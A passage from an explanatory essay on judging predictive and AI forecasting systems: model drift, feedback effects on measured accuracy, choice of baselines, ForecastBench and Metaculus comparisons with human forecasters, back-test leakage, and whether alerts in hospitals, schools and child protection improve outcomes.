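A system can also get worse after a sound test because the world changes. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a sepsis algorithm whose performance fell substantially during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were treating different kinds of patients. Dutta and colleagues looked for such *drift* week by week and found none, but their study lasted less than six months. A model can show no drift for that long and still deteriorate over several years, or suddenly in the next epidemic.

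Some of the change may come from the system itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without treatment. A system flags 80 of them and 160 patients who were never in danger. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations.

| | If nobody acts on the alarms | If doctors treat flagged patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, and deteriorate | 80 | 20 |
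| Flagged, and stay well | 160 | 220 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 33% | 8% |

The warnings lead to treatment that keeps 60 patients from deteriorating, so 60 correct alarms look false in the records. The system would have scored better if the treatment had not worked. A hospital that judged the system by the right-hand column might switch it off. Retraining it on these records could be worse, because the new version would learn that patients like these 60 are usually safe.

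Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. A sepsis alarm may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help qualify the patient as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, since the hospitals were acting on the model's alarms during the test. They found that recorded sepsis was no more common than before, and all the sites had already been using alarms from the first version. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

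### A field where the faults accumulate

Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed machine learning for violence prediction and assessed 38 studies with PROBAST, a standard tool for finding flaws that could bias a prediction model's results. They rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and three at low risk.

Most of the problems were in the statistical analysis. PROBAST recommends at least 20 events per predictor for methods as flexible as these, because with fewer a model can easily fit noise. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten per predictor, and one had 37 predictors and only 46 events. In six studies the predictors may have been part of the outcome's definition, which would be leakage. Only eight studies reported calibration.

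PROBAST rates a study at high risk of bias for a single serious flaw, or for lacking an external test unless the dataset is very large, so a high-risk rating doesn't prove that a model's results are wrong. But the review gives little reason to trust the highest reported accuracy. The model with the highest AUC, 0.99, had no external test and no calibration results, and the study did not report how many violent events it was based on. Another model's AUC fell modestly, from 0.81 to 0.77, when it was tested on a later period. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend none of the current models for use.

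### Which tests are stronger

The designs below run from weakest to strongest as evidence about performance in use.

| Test design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split of one dataset | Memorised cases, if the split is clean | Changes over time, differences between sites, predictors that give the answer away |
| Later period at the same site | Training on information from the future | Differences between sites |
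| Another site | Dependence on one site's patients and record-keeping | Whether the buyer's site is similar, and whether the data were available in time |
| Prospective silent running at the place of use | Use of information that arrives too late, and choices made after seeing the outcomes | Later changes, and what happens when people act on the alarms |

In *silent running*, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores until the outcomes are known. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second version this way. The system can't use information that doesn't exist yet, and its alarms can't change what happens to patients. But doctors still treat the patients they are worried about, so the problem of existing suspicion remains unless researchers also record when treatment began.

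This order has exceptions. A buyer may learn more from a test at ten other hospitals than from a later test at the developer's own hospital, but may learn less from a test done before the pandemic than from a recent one. None of the designs corrects for a misleading proxy, because they all score the system against the same wrong outcome. Where each hospital trains its own version, as with Epic's second model, a good result at one hospital is only indirect evidence about the version used at another.

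Testing a system silently is also much easier before it goes live. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems already relied on the alarms to care for patients and could not turn them off. Once the alarms were in use, measuring their effect would require comparing patients with and without them, ideally in a randomised trial.

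## Accuracy compared with simple rules, people and markets

Even a silent test at the buyer's own site measures only the system's accuracy. To decide whether the system is worth having, the buyer also needs to know how accurate the alternative would have been. Skill is accuracy relative to an alternative, called the baseline, and it can change greatly with the choice of baseline.

Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.12. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.20, and a rule using two facts about each case would score 0.13. The system's skill is 40% against the base rate but only 8% against the rule. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so the buyer has to check that the baseline suits the claim.

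| Claim | Suitable baseline |
| --- | --- |
| The data help to predict the outcome | Always stating the base rate |
| The task needs a complex model | A simple rule or a regression with a few predictors |
| The system can replace staff | The people who do the job now, with their usual information |
| The system tells users something new | Forecasts or market prices that they could already get |

### Simple models and lay people

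In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes in children's lives at age 15, including school grades and eviction (Salganik and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams had thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Measured against simply predicting the average outcome, the best entries had a skill of about 20% for grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four predictors.

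The challenge shows that complex methods added little on survey data from 4,000 families. That may be too few families for such methods to learn from, and the challenge can't settle whether more data would help. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* and concluded that many such outcomes would remain hard to predict even with large datasets.

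COMPAS is a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of people recruited online, who were shown short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. Individuals were right about 62% of the time, COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 20 people was right 67% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

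Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and judges seldom get feedback so quickly. Without it, algorithms outperformed people more clearly. Algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions contained more risk factors, and in three other datasets. These results are good evidence against the claim that lay people predict as well as algorithms, but they don't explain why a court would need COMPAS rather than the formula with two predictors.

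### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

Developers of AI systems that forecast world events often compare them with *superforecasters*, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, of two kinds that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

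- Software generates 250 *dataset questions* from public data series. One from September 2025 asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the past year.
- Another 250 *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Systems on the benchmark's tournament leaderboard can use any tools, and their market questions include the market's forecast, usually from ten days before the systems' own forecasts are due. A separate baseline leaderboard tests ordinary language models without the market's forecast or any tools.

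The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error on the day the forecast is due. If the market probability is 70%, a system puts the probability at 80% and the event happens, the system's error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09. The adjusted score is −0.05, which is 0.05 better than the market. On dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how all the forecasters performed. The overall score gives both kinds of question equal weight.

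In October 2025 the superforecasters still led the best model, GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 (on a scale shifted to resemble an ordinary Brier score). Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard. The *p*-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's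 system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 systems ranked above them on a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions.

These non-significant *p*-values don't establish equality, which would require an equivalence test. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warns that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

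### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a "frozen" human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, whereas those in the 2024 round worked largely alone, and it cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. ForecastBench takes the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but none of the discussion. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether AI can match the service that Good Judgment sells.

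Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. It also quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

The superforecasters may also have had easier or harder questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, tests this for market questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved market questions. Adjusting for how certain the market was on each question changed the lead only to 0.0179, so an unusual mix of questions doesn't explain it. The small number of questions is a bigger problem. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and a new round of human forecasts could narrow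 it.

Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. It fell because the index includes the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen. In April, Good Judgment cited an AI system with a score of 75.8, well behind the superforecasters. Comparing that score with the superforecasters' August score would make the AI system appear more accurate than them.

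### The market price as a baseline

Prediction markets are accurate, so a system that is given a market price can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A user could read the price without paying for an AI system.

Dominus calculated the score that copying would produce. The table uses figures from August 2026, and its last column converts each index back into a Brier score.

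| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| The benchmark's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Market price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

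The basic models barely beat a coin toss without the market price. They improved greatly when given the price, but would have done better still by copying it unchanged. These models have no access to news or other tools, so we can't tell from this result how much Cassi's system relies on prices. But the result means a good score on market questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast events that have no market.

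Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test uses the benchmark's adjusted score, so it compares entries with the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the entrants saw. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate. Entrants with web access could look it up, so it is a reasonable baseline, but a stricter one than the price shown. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than if they had copied the price shown.

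Only Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) beat the market before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need correcting because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already doing well on some of the same questions.

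Some forecasters may still be able to beat the market, despite the lack of a proven winner. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. This gives them a skill of 67% against always saying 50% and 17% against the market. With so few questions and more than 500 comparisons, a real advantage of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

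Similarity to the market doesn't prove copying either, since well-informed forecasters often agree. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test covered few decisions, because it went back only to November 2024 and the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year.

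In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment compares its own forecasts with those of the prediction market Polymarket. On the day before the US elections, its forecasts for 16 races had a Brier score of 0.086, against Polymarket's 0.101. Alaska was still undecided, but Good Judgment would stay ahead whoever won there. About three-quarters of the gap came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats higher chances than the market did. Races on the same night tend to swing together, so the result is closer to one successful judgement about the Democrats' strength than to 16 separate tests.

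### Metaculus's contests with professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running contests in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of AI bots answer the same new questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots for the bot team by their results on the other questions, so luck in the selection could not inflate the team's score on the 99 that the professionals answered.

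The score is 100 times the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, with some adjustment for numeric questions. Zero means equal accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 49% instead of 60%).

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
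| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last row comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with the interval calculated from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. The contest in the second quarter of 2025 had 93 shared questions, about as many as the one in spring 2026, and their intervals don't overlap, so the bots' improvement over that year is very unlikely to be luck. The change from spring to summer 2026 is well within the range of chance.

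Neither 2026 contest showed a significant difference between the teams, but the spring result is stronger evidence that they were nearly equal, even though the summer gap was smaller. If a difference of up to five points had been defined in advance as unimportant, the spring result would pass an equivalence test, because its 90% interval, about −4.3 to 1.8, lies inside that margin. The summer interval, about −5.5 to 5.0, is slightly too wide. With a margin of three points, neither result would pass.

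These results apply to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so a buyer can't assume that any given AI forecaster will match professionals. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The questions also resolve within months, so the contests don't test long-range forecasts.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, notes that professional forecasters use language models too. Contests against these professionals may therefore understate AI's lead over people working without it, but professionals with their usual tools are still the right baseline for a buyer.

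Some forecasters have changed their minds about AI. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems were now close to human performance. A year earlier, he had argued that they could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, so both sides of this debate have commercial interests. The contests are better evidence than either side's opinion because Metaculus scores both teams on outcomes that neither knew in advance.

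### Why back-tests are weaker evidence

Waiting for events takes months, so developers often run *back-tests*, in which a system forecasts past events as if it did not know what happened. These tests are prone to leakage, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can reach the system.

The way a developer selects test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a developer in December 2026 collects forecasting questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The answer must be yes, because the question could not have resolved to no before the deadline. A system that recognized how the developer had selected the questions could answer this one correctly without knowing anything about space travel.

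Search engines can also leak the answers. Developers usually let the system search the web but exclude pages from after the date of the pretend forecast. El Lahib and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of questions, the filter let through at least one page with substantial information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. Leaks can occur because news sites update old articles or add links to newer stories beside them. A language model that used the leaky pages had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.242 when it used pages without leaks. Its skill compared with always saying 50% was therefore 57% with the leaks and 3% without them.

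Even without web access, a model may have learned the outcome in training. It may contain information about events after its published training cut-off date, for example because its developer updated it later. Telling the model to ignore this information is not enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were only told to respond as if the outcome were unknown.

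The same review describes two claims that AI had matched or beaten human forecasters in back-tests. In one, a system by Phan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. But the researchers had recalibrated the system's probabilities and not the crowd's. Without this step, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal test on other questions did not reproduce the claimed result.

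The other system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread at random, a system that reads 30 results per question would have about a 39% chance of encountering at least one. The lead over superforecasters is only 0.003, so a few leaked answers could determine which ranked higher. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets, which they acknowledge were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market.

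Back-tests remain useful for choosing between versions of a system during development. But they are much weaker evidence than ForecastBench and Metaculus that AI matches the best people, because those two collect forecasts before the outcomes occur.

### Live hurricane forecasts

The evidence for Google DeepMind's hurricane model is stronger than for most AI forecasters. The company claims in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that the model can give an extra day of warning. People outside the company have also scored the model's live forecasts against the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

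James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compared the errors in forecasts of where storms would go. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports his results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error of any publicly available model in the comparison. Its errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecast, which is a skill of up to 30% against professional forecasters.

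In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the conventional European and American models were at least a day too late and too far west. One storm proves little, and the most impressive forecasts attract the most attention. Seasonal averages are better evidence because they aren't selected for success. In mid-October, Franklin's preliminary figures for the season still showed the DeepMind model predicting storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts.

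This comparison avoids most of the faults described above. The forecasts existed before the storms arrived, so the outcomes could not have influenced them, and the baseline is the forecast the public already receives. DeepMind's model had also beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025, so it is unlikely to have been just the luckiest of many models in 2026. The number of storms still limits the comparison's precision, because successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors.

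However, the official forecast is not an independent human baseline. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its forecasts in 2025. The 30% is therefore the gap between the model alone and forecasters who could already see its output, and it doesn't measure how well they would have done without it.

The advantage is also limited to storm tracks. On intensity, DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecast, and the best results came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. Lowry reports that the European centre's AI model, which had predicted tracks well in 2025, was worse than simple climatology at predicting intensity.

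The official forecast has a larger track error partly because the Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Officials have to plan evacuations around those forecasts, and a model's track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around far more.

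## Whether accurate predictions lead to better decisions

Like the Hurricane Center, anyone who uses predictions has to weigh accuracy against consequences and decide how likely an event must be before acting on it.

Suppose that acting gains *B* if the event is coming and costs *H* if it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of the event is *p*, acting gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. This is positive when:

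*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The best threshold for operating depends on how the harm of an unnecessary operation compares with the benefit of a necessary one. If the harm is a ninth of the benefit, the threshold is 10%, which doctors often use for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Van Calster and colleagues interpret the other thresholds that clinicians proposed in the same way. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each true one, and 40% means accepting up to three for every two.

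The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Before recalibration, ADNEX understated the risk of cancer, so doctors who used its 10% threshold were really applying a higher one.

### Net benefit

*Net benefit* applies the same trade-off to all the cases in a test:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × *H*/*B*) / all cases

The invented system raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 cases. If a false alarm does 1/19 as much harm as a true alarm does good, the system's net benefit is (80 − 495/19) / 10,000 = 0.0054. That is as good as finding 54 events per 10,000 cases without any false alarms. Never acting has a net benefit of 0, and acting on every case has a net benefit of (100 − 9,900/19) / 10,000 = −0.042.

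If a false alarm does a quarter as much harm as a true alarm does good, the system scores −0.0044, so following its alarms is worse than having no system. It breaks even when the ratio of harm to benefit is 80/495, or about one sixth. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of 13.9%, which is also the share of the system's alarms that are right. In general, following a system's alarms is better than never acting if that share, called the positive predictive value, is above the user's threshold.

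A user for whom false alarms are that harmful could also raise the system's threshold. The next table assumes that the scores follow normal distributions, as in the section on discrimination, and that the probabilities are calibrated.

| Cost of a false alarm, as a share of the gain from a true one | Best threshold | Net benefit of the existing alarms | Net benefit at the best threshold | Net benefit of always acting |
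| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/99 | 1% | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0 |
| 1/19 | 5% | 0.0054 | 0.0057 | −0.042 |
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0046 | −0.10 |
| 1/4 | 20% | −0.0044 | 0.0034 | −0.24 |

With a threshold of 20%, the system would raise about 104 alarms, 48 of them right, and would again be better than nothing.

A *decision curve* plots the last two columns against the threshold, with a flat line at zero for never acting. Readers find the threshold that suits them and see which line is highest there. If a system's line is highest over the whole range of reasonable thresholds, readers don't need to agree on a threshold.

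ADNEX should be compared with advanced surgery for everyone, because almost half of the women had cancer. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for surgery for everyone. This difference is small but not trivial. ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine spared operations, the net gain is 116 spared operations, or 13 for every 100 women examined.

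### Who sets the costs

The ratio *H*/*B* is a value judgement. Van Calster and colleagues note that it can vary with the patient, the health system and the clinician. Clinicians proposed the range for ADNEX, and patients might have chosen a different one. A decision curve shows whether disagreement about the ratio matters, but not which ratio to use.

Net benefit also combines gains and losses for different people. When a fraud model wrongly flags an honest claimant, the claimant is harmed, while taxpayers gain from the correct flags. The total would be the same if every false alarm fell on a single ethnic group. Calculating net benefit for each group would reveal this, but someone would still have to decide how much inequality to accept.

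Limited staff also affect which cases a team should check. Suppose a team could check only 104 of every 10,000 cases. Even if it thought that any case above 5% deserved a check, its best policy would be to check the 104 with the highest scores, which amounts to a threshold of 20%. It would find about 48 events this way, compared with about 14 if it checked the first 104 of the existing 575 alarms to arrive.

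### From an alarm to a benefit

Net benefit is calculated as if every true alarm produced its full gain. In practice, an alarm helps only if it comes early enough, gives staff new information and leads them to take an action that works.

Suppose that 60 of the invented system's 80 true alarms come early enough to act on, and that staff already suspect half of those 60 events. They respond to half of the remaining 30 alarms, and their action works a third of the time. The system then helps five people. Raising its sensitivity from 80% to 100% would help about one more person, while getting staff to respond to every alarm would help five more.

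Real systems lose much of their value at these steps. The Epic Sepsis Model flagged 843 sepsis cases at Michigan, but doctors had already treated most of them. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a year-long hospital study in which a system raised alarms for 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the flagged patients within 24 hours.

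*Alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore alarms after seeing many false ones, may be one reason staff did not reassess some flagged patients. Even among those patients, only 2.07% had a cardiac arrest on the ward. But staff may also have had good reasons not to respond, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The rate was 1.06% among patients whom staff did reassess, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of the benefit of responding, because staff chose whom to reassess. Some patients may also have been counted as not reassessed because their hearts stopped before anyone had time to respond.

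Better models can reduce the number of work-ups needed to find each patient who is deteriorating. A review described in *MultiCardioNet* found that statistical models required 4.9 work-ups per true case, compared with 7.1 for older scoring systems.

People can also trust a score too much or too little. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people tend to trust algorithms' predictions over human judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites several studies in which people overrode algorithms and made worse decisions. The net effect of giving people a score is therefore hard to predict from its accuracy and has to be measured.

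### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools scores estimating each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of about 215,000 students and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The scores overstated the risk of dropping out, but this mattered little to schools that used them only to rank students.

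To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label, a method called *regression discontinuity*. These students had nearly identical scores, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off would probably be an effect of the label. The researchers estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

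This result neither establishes that the warnings helped nor rules out a large benefit. Although the dataset is large, the estimate relies on only 1,888 students near the cut-off. It also compares a high-risk label with a moderate-risk one, so it doesn't measure the system's effect on students at the greatest risk.

If the effect was small, one likely reason is how schools used the predictions. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. About a third of districts did not regularly open the scores.

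Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students the first model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the second model. They argue that help that raises each student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points would work equally well in either group.

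That conclusion depends on assuming a fixed five-point gain. If the help instead worked for a fixed share of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, choosing by individual score would reach 39 such students per 100 rather than 32, and so help 22% more. The case for choosing by school is stronger on practical grounds, because choosing that way requires less personal data and allows remedies such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

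The evidence is somewhat better for another school warning system, which researchers tested in a randomised trial of 73 schools. After a year, fewer students were chronically absent. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports that the system reduced course failures, while Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. A year was too short to show whether more students would graduate.

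### Alerts in hospitals

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies that compared care with and without an AI tool in live use. Six were randomised. The tools generally improved what staff did, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

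One of the three followed an alert for deteriorating patients as it was introduced in 19 US hospitals. Remote nurses reviewed the system's hourly scores. Among 43,949 hospital stays that met the criteria for an alert, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running than in hospitals that did not have it yet (95% interval 10% to 22%). Because the study compared hospitals in this way, the comparison did not depend on which alerts staff chose to act on.

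*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, in a study of the sepsis alert TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. The alert may not have caused this difference, because clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to diagnose and treat. A randomised trial of another sepsis alert, which also notified a pharmacist, avoids this problem. Among its 598 patients, those in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for those without the alert. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days, compared with 22.5).

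Other trials have had less clear results. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a recent randomised trial in which a ward displayed patients' risk but did not require any response. Outcomes did not improve, possibly because no response was required, but the model was also weak, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.73. Three hospitals in the paper's own Korean study also displayed a risk score beside patients' vital signs, but they first trained staff in what a high score meant and expected it to prompt early reassessment.

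*Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a randomised trial of 19,785 patients in which blood-clot alerts cut hospital-acquired clots by 46%. The absolute reduction was 0.23 percentage points, or one clot prevented for about every 435 patients. Yet the share of patients who received appropriate preventive treatment did not rise, though doctors used more mechanical devices and stronger drug treatment. Other hospitals can't be confident of the same result until someone explains how the alerts reduced clots.

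More evidence on cardiac arrest alerts will come from a trial that introduces an alert to groups of patients in random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the plan in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. Some of these researchers work for VUNO, the company behind the system, so it is useful that they published the plan before the results.

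### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills tested a score in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Its AUC was 0.76, slightly lower than the AUC of Wisconsin's warnings.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could see the score for about half of the households, chosen at random, but not for the rest. They did not have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Children in the group with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (*p* = 0.046).

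The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The *p*-value is only just below the usual threshold, and Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method for combining them. However, randomisation rules out most of the alternative explanations that weaken the hospital studies.

The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They investigated no more families overall and no more children with high scores, so they were not simply following the scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have worked less well, but they had to model this because the law did not allow them to test it.

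### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimization* for using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that many such systems should not be used at all. Their argument has five steps.

1. Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. A system that fails to deliver on those claims is not legitimate.
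2. Seven flaws undermine the claims. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, proxies differ from the real goal, and the people in the data differ from those whom the system will judge. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and technical fixes can't remove unequal error rates. Proper appeals cost so much that they cancel the savings, and people change their behaviour to get a better score.
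3. The flaws arise from steps that every developer has to take, so they should recur. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each one.
4. Developers can't remove the flaws without losing what makes the systems attractive. Measuring the effects of decisions, for example, may take experiments and years of waiting.
5. The burden of proof should therefore be on developers to justify a system, rather than on critics to show that it does harm.

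The first flaw is the most relevant here, because a score that predicts which students will drop out doesn't show which of them would stay if the school helped. A student may be at high risk because the family is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't help. Earlier researchers argued that some decisions need only a prediction, such as whether to carry an umbrella, since the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem that simple.

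The third step is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems from 47 because they had serious consequences and enough documentation, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are. Some of the partial evidence about a system comes from similar ones. A flawed system also isn't necessarily worse than its alternative, because people who decide without algorithms face unpredictable outcomes and poor proxies too.

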